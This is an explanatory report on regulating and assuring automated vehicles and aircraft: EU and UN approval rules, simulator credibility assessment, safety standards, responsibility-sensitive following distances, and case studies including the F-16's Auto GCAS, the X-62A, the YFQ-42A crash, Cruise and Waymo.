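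Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, which means that a public authority, or a testing organisation working for it, must examine and certify a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the new UN rules for type approval of automated vehicles rely on a safety case, the regulators' name for an assurance case, instead of a single performance figure. Approval does not depend on a fixed failure rate like aviation's one in a billion. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes the benchmark as a competent and careful human driver.

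The EU's rules give a number only in a footnote, which suggests that manufacturers could aim for at most one death per 10 million hours of operation and lets them use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or more than two years for a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving day and night. Manufacturers therefore have to argue from scenarios, tests and simulation.

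### The EU and UN rules at the end of 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is the EU's main text on driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Until this year, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated parking so that the limit could be lifted for that use first. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) then allowed cars with these parking systems to be approved in unlimited numbers, but driverless taxis remain under the limit.

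EU countries still decide whether and where driverless vehicles may operate. In November 2026, committees of the European Parliament backed a draft under which countries would recognise each other's authorisations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety*. The full Parliament must still vote on its negotiating mandate.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, in two versions with the same requirements. One, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada supported the other version, a Global Technical Regulation. It belongs to a separate agreement without mutual recognition of approvals,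 and each country must write it into its own law. China is already drafting mandatory standards based on it, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

The rules are probably not yet in force. An official of the UN working party expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an effective date about a month after adoption, but didn't name an official. Guidance on interpreting the rules was still in draft when they were adopted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a revised version for review in September.

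### How a simulator becomes evidence

The EU regulation calls the procedure a credibility assessment. It applies to the whole toolchain, meaning the linked programs that simulate the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings. The manufacturer has to work through seven tasks:

1. State what the simulation is for, list its assumptions and known limitations, and justify how far its results may differ from real ones.
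2. Keep a record of every version, trace each result to the version that produced it, and document the training of the people who use it.
3. Assess how much harm an error in each tool could cause, which determines whether the tool needs a full assessment.
4. Look for programming errors, estimate rounding and other numerical errors, and vary the inputs to find out which ones matter most.
5. Compare the simulation with physical tests. The measures may include detection rates, the vehicle's position over time or the moment when braking starts.
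6. Estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and the model, calculate its effect on the results, and add safety margins where needed.
7. Collect all this in a simulation handbook.

The authority reviews the handbook and may run its own physical tests. The outcome is an "envelope", the range of uses for which the toolchain counts as credible.

Suppose a manufacturer shows that simulated stopping distances are within 5 per cent of the real ones. A car at 60 kilometres per hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 23 metres to stop, so the simulation could be wrong by up to 1.2 metres. If a simulated car stops half a metre from a pedestrian, the real one might hit them. The manufacturer would have to count a run as a success only if the simulated car stops at least 1.2 metres away.

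The regulation does not specify whether 5 per cent is good enough. The manufacturer proposes the tolerance and the authority judges the justification. The authority has even less say over the competence of the simulation team, because it "may not substitute its judgment" for the manufacturer's. Two companies could therefore pass the same assessment with simulators of very different accuracy. None of the seven tasks requires a bound on the difference between the simulated and the real failure rate.

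The UN rules take a similar approach. The French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023) lists the five pillars of the UN method: simulation, tests on a closed site, tests on open roads, an audit, and feedback from operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission proposed wording during the final negotiations that would let the authority run its own confirmatory tests in simulation, within the toolchain's scope and capability. Such a test would check the manufacturer's claims about the driving software, but if it used the manufacturer's toolchain, it would share that toolchain's errors.

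### Physical tests and reports from the road

Under the EU regulation, simulation cannot replace the required physical tests. The authority must conduct or witness these tests, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road layout. Most take place on a track and some on public roads. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 kilometres per hour, and in another, the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more.

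To pass the test for false alarms, the vehicle must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid. Without this test, an overcautious monitor could pass every collision test and still cause rear-end crashes.

The regulation requires much of what a runtime assurance architecture does, though it does not prescribe one. The vehicle must recognise when it is leaving its operational design domain and when a fault prevents it from driving. It must then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place, normally decelerating at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may move off again only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone, so the rule for returning control is latched.

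A manufacturer that uses a separate backup system must explain how control switches to the backup, how the backup checks itself and where it stops being effective. The authority tests the response to faults by feeding false signals into individual units. These tests can expose a broken switching rule, but they are less useful for finding cases where perception works as designed and still misses a pedestrian. The authority must therefore also test scenarios with objects that are hard to detect.

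After approval, the manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay. It has one month to report operation outside the approved conditions or a failure to reach a safe stop when one was needed. It must also show in a yearly report that the vehicle's performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before approval. The vehicle records each emergency manoeuvre and each minimal risk manoeuvre, so engineers can see how often the backup acts.

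### A complex driver and a simple checker

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a software bug or a failed chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and whether people could still prevent it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

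A driverless car has no driver to correct its mistakes, so many of its functions would need to meet level D. Hardly anyone knows how to develop a large neural network to that level. The standard allows a workaround called decomposition, in which engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. In one permitted division, the first component needs only ordinary quality management and the second must meet level D.

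Engineers often call this arrangement "doer and checker". The doer, the primary controller, proposes paths, and the checker, a level D monitor, rejects unsafe ones. Engineers must show that no single cause, such as the failure of a shared power supply, processor or sensor, can disable both. The backup controller must also be of suitable quality.

When a neural network drives the vehicle, ISO 26262 can establish that the computer runs the network as its developers built it and that the monitor and backup meet their specifications, but not that the network drives well. The standard's numerical targets, such as less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at level D, cover only random hardware failures.

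### Hazards without any fault

A car can also cause an accident when nothing in it is broken. For example, its perception software may be unable to tell a white truck from clouds even though all the hardware and code work as specified. An ISO 26262 analysis of malfunctions would not identify this problem.

ISO 21448, published in 2022 after a preliminary version in 2019, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle shape, that can turn a design limitation into a hazard. They then improve the function or restrict its use, and test the result. The EU regulation makes the same division. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions, and operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from limitations such as missed detections. Its assessors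 must be competent in both standards.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Testing can reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, and redesign can then make them safe. For a driving system trained by machine learning, engineers can show that they have dealt with the triggering conditions they found. To claim that few remain undiscovered, they need to run the system in representative traffic for a long time, and that evidence has the same statistical limits as any road testing.

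UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the whole safety argument for an autonomous product. The developer writes an assurance case with claims, reasons and evidence. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, including machine learning, sensor limitations, maintenance and the behaviour of other people. It does not prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks whether the case is complete and well supported.

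The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. If the case claims that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians and the records show 5 in 1,000, the developer has to correct the system or the argument, even if nobody was hurt. Conformance to UL 4600 can show that the developer has a reasoned, reviewable case for the learned driver, but it doesn't strengthen weak evidence, and a case built on an inaccurate simulator may still look complete.

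### A following distance that a monitor can enforce

These standards cover how to develop a system and argue that it is safe, but they don't define safe driving. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, proposed a formal definition, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

Its best-known rule sets the distance to the car in front. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ that of the front car. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$. It then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at $b_{max}$ at most. The minimum safe distance is

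$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}}\right).$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's.

Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 metres per second squared, $b_{min}$ is 4 and $b_{max}$ is 8. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before braking and is then moving at 21 metres per second. It needs another 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds of driving at the initial speed.

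A monitor can check this inequality in every cycle and trigger braking when the gap becomes too small. The rule defines a safe set, as in the car-and-wall example, but with a moving obstacle. RSS has similar formulas for sideways distance, and rules for right of way and blocked views. If every road user follows all of these rules and the assumed limits are right, no collisions occur.

Other road users do not always follow the RSS rules. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second when one moves into the lane 5 metres ahead of the other and immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The front car stops after 25 metres, which leaves the rear car 30 metres to stop. Even if the rear car brakes equally hard after half a second, it needs 35 metres, so the cars collide. Under RSS the rear car is not to blame, because the distance was safe until the other car cut in, but its passengers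 may still be injured.

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues reply that no rule could guarantee more. A car on a motorway with others in front, behind and on both sides cannot escape if one of them steers into it, and a car that avoided every such situation could hardly drive at all. Another of their rules requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if it would not be to blame. If the gap had been 15 metres, braking at 4 metres per second squared would have led to a collision, but full braking would have prevented it, so the rule would have required full braking.

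A second objection is that the guarantee depends on the numbers assumed. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres, and a monitor set to 40.4 metres no longer guarantees safety. Assuming the worst value for every number would make the car leave gaps so large that other drivers would constantly fill them. The inventors answer that society and regulators should choose the values, and that a formula at least makes the choice visible. The standard IEEE 2846 (2022) lists the kinds of assumptions such models need but does not set their values.

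The rule also depends on accurate measurements of the other car's distance and speed. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues treat perception as a separate problem and propose using several sensing systems whose failures are nearly independent, so that engineers can test each one with far less data. That independence is hard to demonstrate, as it is for other diverse sensing systems.

The EU regulation draws a comparable line between collisions that a vehicle must avoid and those it need not. When somebody cuts in, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

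$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed, $\beta$ the braking (6 metres per second squared for a car with belted passengers), $\rho$ a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.08 seconds, or a gap of 10.8 metres. The vehicle need not avoid a closer cut-in, nor one by a road user who was visible for less than 0.72 seconds beforehand.

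### The US federal position in 2026

NHTSA has not adopted safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, but Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency was developing them. NHTSA plans to start by asking the public how to assess the vehicles' performance. It expects to identify skills that vehicles must demonstrate in objective, practicable and repeatable tests, along with measures to predict and track safety. Such tests suit self-certification better than a safety case, because a manufacturer can run them itself and NHTSA can repeat them.

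The concrete proposals of 2026 concern equipment. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only for automated driving, according to Popa's *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In October NHTSA proposed removing the requirement for manual lighting controls in such vehicles and standardising optional cyan lamps that identify a vehicle as automated. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) also lists an early December workshop on exemptions, guidance and modernising standards.

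None of these proposals requires a monitor or an assessment of the developer's simulator. The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but NHTSA would have to turn the text into a federal rule before it applied to American developers. An American developer may follow UL 4600 or the UN's credibility assessment voluntarily, but no federal official has to approve the result before the vehicle carries passengers.

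### Beyond the validated range

A toolchain that has passed the European assessment has reproduced selected measurements from physical tests, in listed scenarios and within a tolerance that the authority accepted. Siemens, which sells simulation software, reports that it worked with the Dutch vehicle authority and the Commission's research centre from October 2022 to apply each step of the assessment to automated parking. Parking is comparatively easy to simulate because the cars move slowly and make only short stops. The exercise shows that companies and authorities can carry out the procedure, but not that it would work equally well for city driving.

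If a manufacturer has validated simulated emergency stops on dry and wet asphalt at up to 60 kilometres per hour, the approval does not cover simulated stops on ice, even if the program has a setting for ice. The EU regulation also requires the validation scenarios to be sufficient for the toolchain to perform "in the same manner" outside them. But it gives no test for this, and agreement between simulation and physical tests within the validated range cannot establish it without an assumption about how the error changes outside that range.

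A simulator that reproduces every stop correctly still does not show how often the car will have to stop. Other drivers may change their behaviour once they can recognise an automated car. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reports that Maxim Vovenko, commenting on the American proposal for cyan lamps, warned that some drivers would cut in front of such cars because they expect them to yield. A traffic model built from earlier recordings would include too few of these manoeuvres, and the manufacturer would learn of the error only from reports on vehicles already in service.

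## How runtime assurance has performed in operation

The best-documented runtime assurance system in service is Auto GCAS, which pulls F-16 fighters away from the ground. It has saved pilots' lives, but it handles only one hazard, the ground, and has an onboard map of it. Driverless cars operate among people, whose positions can't be mapped in advance, and in one case a car's fallback manoeuvre badly injured a pedestrian.

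### A rescue over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and the aircraft went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that it dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times telling the student to recover. At the third call Auto GCAS, a forward-simulation monitor, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at the dive's average rate of descent.

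Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the student regained consciousness, saw the ground and began to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already acted. Nobody can know whether the student would have reacted in time without it. Any count of lives saved depends on judgements about what would have happened without the system.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

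Auto GCAS's recovery manoeuvre must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable. The system must also stay inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it stayed active with a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

To avoid needless interventions, Auto GCAS must not act during landings, and pilots can switch it off. For low flying, they can also switch from the normal mode to a minimum mode, which has smaller safety margins above the terrain and therefore gives less protection.

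To define a "needless" intervention by Auto GCAS, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention with less time than that remaining does not count as needless, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

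The limit requires precise predictions, because one that is 1.5 seconds too optimistic can end in a crash, and one that is too pessimistic makes the system interrupt a pilot who is in control.

False alarms can also reduce protection by leading pilots to turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough. If Auto GCAS prevented 98 per cent of ground collisions when on, but pilots switched it off for a tenth of their flying, it would prevent only about 88 per cent overall, assuming the danger was the same throughout. False alarms are less of a concern for a lift door, because reopening it unnecessarily delays passengers by a few seconds, while failing to detect a person may cause an injury.

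Designers also had to decide how far a pilot may override the recovery manoeuvre. An early test version always let the pilot override it. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, as saying that overriding it in the wrong direction for 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The general requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list still allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery. A human primary controller can therefore stop the monitor's recovery, a possibility that the usual safety proofs for runtime assurance exclude.

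### How good the F-16's record is

By the end of development testing in 2010, the system had performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If these pull-ups were independent and representative of real emergencies, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.18 per cent. But test pilots deliberately created the situations that triggered the pull-ups, and the aircraft's sensors were presumably working.

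The number of Auto GCAS rescues has grown since the system entered service in 2014. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, by Hook and Skoog, gave an earlier count of nine lives saved. The highest count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, comes from *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying an intact aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

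The rescues alone could not establish the 98 per cent figure. Even if the system had faced exactly 11 imminent crashes and prevented them all, the zero-failure formula would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it prevents at least 76 per cent of such crashes. A better estimate would need the number of equipped aircraft that still hit the ground, and a nuisance rate would need the number of unwanted pull-ups. The Air Force does not appear to publish either number. Thuloweit says a test squadron checks fixes for problems found in the field, but doesn't say what they were.

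The record is still strong evidence that a monitor can work for years on hundreds of aircraft and gain its users' trust. Hobbs and colleagues attribute part of that trust to the manoeuvre itself, because pilots are already taught to roll level and pull up. However, the success depends on conditions that many learned controllers will not have. The primary controller is a trained human who rarely flies at the ground by mistake, the terrain is fixed and mapped in advance, and one manoeuvre is nearly always suitable. A car in a city has to find hazards with its own sensors, and those hazards may move into its path during the escape.

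### A fault that disabled both pilot and monitor

On 6 May 2023 an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea into low cloud. About 11 seconds later it lost part of its electrical power. The fault cut off valid data from the combined satellite and inertial navigation unit, according to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The main attitude display, which shows how the aircraft is tilted relative to the horizon, kept moving but was wrong, and the pilot got no warning to ignore it.

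The pilot noticed that the main and standby displays disagreed and could not work out which to trust. When the aircraft left the cloud, it was too low and descending too steeply to recover. The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground, less than three minutes after take-off, and had only minor injuries. The impact destroyed the aircraft, which was worth about 29 million dollars.

Auto GCAS was on board but did not act. It had recorded a failure of its own around the time of the power loss, and it needed the same navigation data that the pilot had lost. A second function, which lets a disoriented pilot request an automatic recovery, was unavailable for the same reason, and the pilot did not try it.

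The system stayed inactive after the failure, as required, and acting on a false horizon could have made matters worse. But the same fault left the pilot in need of rescue and kept the system from intervening. More reliable monitor software would not prevent such shared failures, which Littlewood and Rushby's bound counts separately. An independent source of attitude data might have helped, but the monitor would also have needed a way to determine which source was right.

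The aircraft had reported an Auto GCAS failure nine days before the accident. Technicians replaced the navigation unit's batteries, and the system passed its checks. The same failure report appeared on the accident flight. The investigators found no evidence that the repair was relevant and could not determine what caused the power loss. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024), they did not blame the pilot.

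### The same idea in a light aircraft

NASA later rebuilt the ground-collision software so that engineers could adapt it to other aircraft. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version for small private aeroplanes in an FAA-sponsored project, reported in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle*. They measured protection and nuisance separately, which is not possible from the published F-16 record.

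To test protection, they simulated more than 60,000 situations with a model of a Cessna 172 and an autopilot they had built to fly the recovery. The monitor intervened 49,804 times and prevented a collision in 98.45 per cent of those cases, so about 770 interventions failed. It did better over flat land than in mountains. A slow aircraft may lack the engine power to climb away from a slope, so even an early warning may not help.

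The monitor can choose to climb straight ahead or while turning left or right. It succeeded in 98.78 per cent of right turns but only 96.61 per cent of left turns, where its predicted path was also less accurate. Errors in the terrain map had little effect, partly because the method that compresses the map can overstate the terrain's height but not understate it. The aircraft recovered even in the worst case, when the map was wrong by 150 feet.

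These results favour the monitor because the researchers had tuned its path predictions to the same simulated aircraft and autopilot that then flew the recovery. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the effect of errors in the simulation model.

To measure how often the monitor would intervene needlessly, Hook and colleagues replayed position broadcasts from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, and checked when it would have taken over. None of the flights ended in a collision, but the monitor would have intervened needlessly on more than 30 per cent of them.

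Most of the false alarms occurred near airports, where a normal landing looks like a descent into terrain. The software should suppress the monitor near a runway, but sometimes failed to do so. The monitor also reacted when pilots touched down and took off again, or practised emergency landings. Some of the false alarms came from errors in the broadcast altitudes, so the rate in a real cockpit could be lower.

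A pilot would soon turn off a system that intervened on nearly every third flight. In the simulations, most interventions left more than the intended clearance of 50 feet, so the monitor could often have intervened later. Hook and colleagues recommend further tuning and accept that it may reduce protection somewhat. A system can therefore have a protection rate of about 98 per cent, close to the figure claimed for the F-16, and still not be ready for use.

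### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified F-16, is one of the few full-size aircraft that learned controllers have flown in fast, close manoeuvres. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, controllers trained by reinforcement learning flew it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. They also flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it.

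The aircraft's conventional systems could disconnect an experimental controller that exceeded preset limits, and safety pilots on board could switch the AI off. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to do so during the dogfights. It gave no figure for how often the conventional systems had disconnected the AI.

That figure matters for judging the learned pilots. If the automatic limits never acted, the AI stayed within them by itself, and the flights provided no evidence about how well the limits work. If they acted often, the flights provided that evidence, but the AI did not stay within the limits by itself. Even 21 flights without an intervention would only put an upper bound of about 13 per cent of flights on the intervention rate. The flights show that engineers can test learned controllers in a real fighter with people ready to take over, but not that the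 controllers could fly safely without those people.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed fighter that General Atomics is developing for the US Air Force. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss.

Early reports attributed the accident to a wrong value for the aircraft's weight and balance. The manufacturer, General Atomics, later gave a similar explanation in *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), saying that the autopilot had miscalculated the weight and centre of gravity. The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, technical authorities approved a software change, and flights had resumed by 21 May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot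 designed for this aircraft.

The crash is not known to involve a learned controller. An autopilot carries out commands from the mission software above it, so a monitor that checked only those commands could have approved every one, and the aircraft could still have crashed. The company has not said whether a runtime monitor was running or what it did.

A wrong weight would also cause errors in a monitor that simulates an escape manoeuvre. If the aircraft is 10 per cent heavier than the simulated one, the lift that should produce a 5 g pull-up produces only about 4.5 g, and the aircraft needs more height to recover. A monitor that takes its weight estimate from the autopilot would have the same error as the autopilot.

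Air & Space Forces Magazine's *General Atomics CCA Crashes in California, Test Flights Paused* reported that, on the day of the crash, a company spokesman said procedures and safeguards had worked. This is plausible if they were meant to protect people on the ground, but they did not protect the aircraft.

### When the fallback manoeuvre did the harm

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but too late to avoid hitting her. It stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

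Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact. The car was programmed to leave the traffic lane after a side impact if it could still drive. A side camera still showed part of the woman's legs, but the software was not tracking her. The car made its final stop only after the software detected unusual wheel movement, which it attributed to a vehicle fault.

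Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision, because a car standing in a traffic lane may cause another collision. It is safer than staying put only if nobody is under the car. Here the car was already in the safer state when it stopped, but its design treated the roadside as safer. The manoeuvre seems to have run largely as programmed, so a test that checked only whether the car reached the roadside would have passed it.

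The EU requires checks before a car moves off again, but these would help only if they could detect a person under the car. Cruise's self-checks examined the vehicle rather than its surroundings, where the danger was.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and changed it so that they would stay stopped after similar collisions. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without one. Road testing is therefore unlikely to find a fault like this before it hurts somebody. Engineers could have found it by asking, for each fallback manoeuvre, what would happen if the car had misclassified the emergency.

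### Driverless fleets since then

Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could handle them, and some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the normal procedure mostly worked.

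Waiting for remote staff to confirm is cautious for a single car, but a fleet shares those staff, and one event can make hundreds of cars need them at once. Stationary cars may also block an ambulance or a fire engine. A backup set that is safe for each vehicle may therefore be unsafe for the city, and a test with one car would not reveal the problem.

In the same month, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because it could let them drive past stopped school buses, which American law forbids while children are getting on or off. NHTSA had already opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo updated the software. A monitor that only checks distances to other road users might permit this, because the road beside the bus can be empty until a child runs out.

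These incidents show particular weaknesses but not how safe the cars are overall. Waymo's own researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse (95 per cent confidence interval, 39 to 99 per cent). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but even a 39 per cent reduction would be substantial.

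The comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the average American death rate, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would be weak evidence. The result also depends on how well the estimates of human crash rates match the streets and times of day in which Waymo operates, and on how many minor human crashes go unreported.

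Crash rates also cannot show how much of a system's safety comes from the monitor and how much from the primary controller. To show that, a company would have to publish how often its safety mechanisms intervened, how many of those interventions were necessary, and how often a fallback manoeuvre made matters worse.
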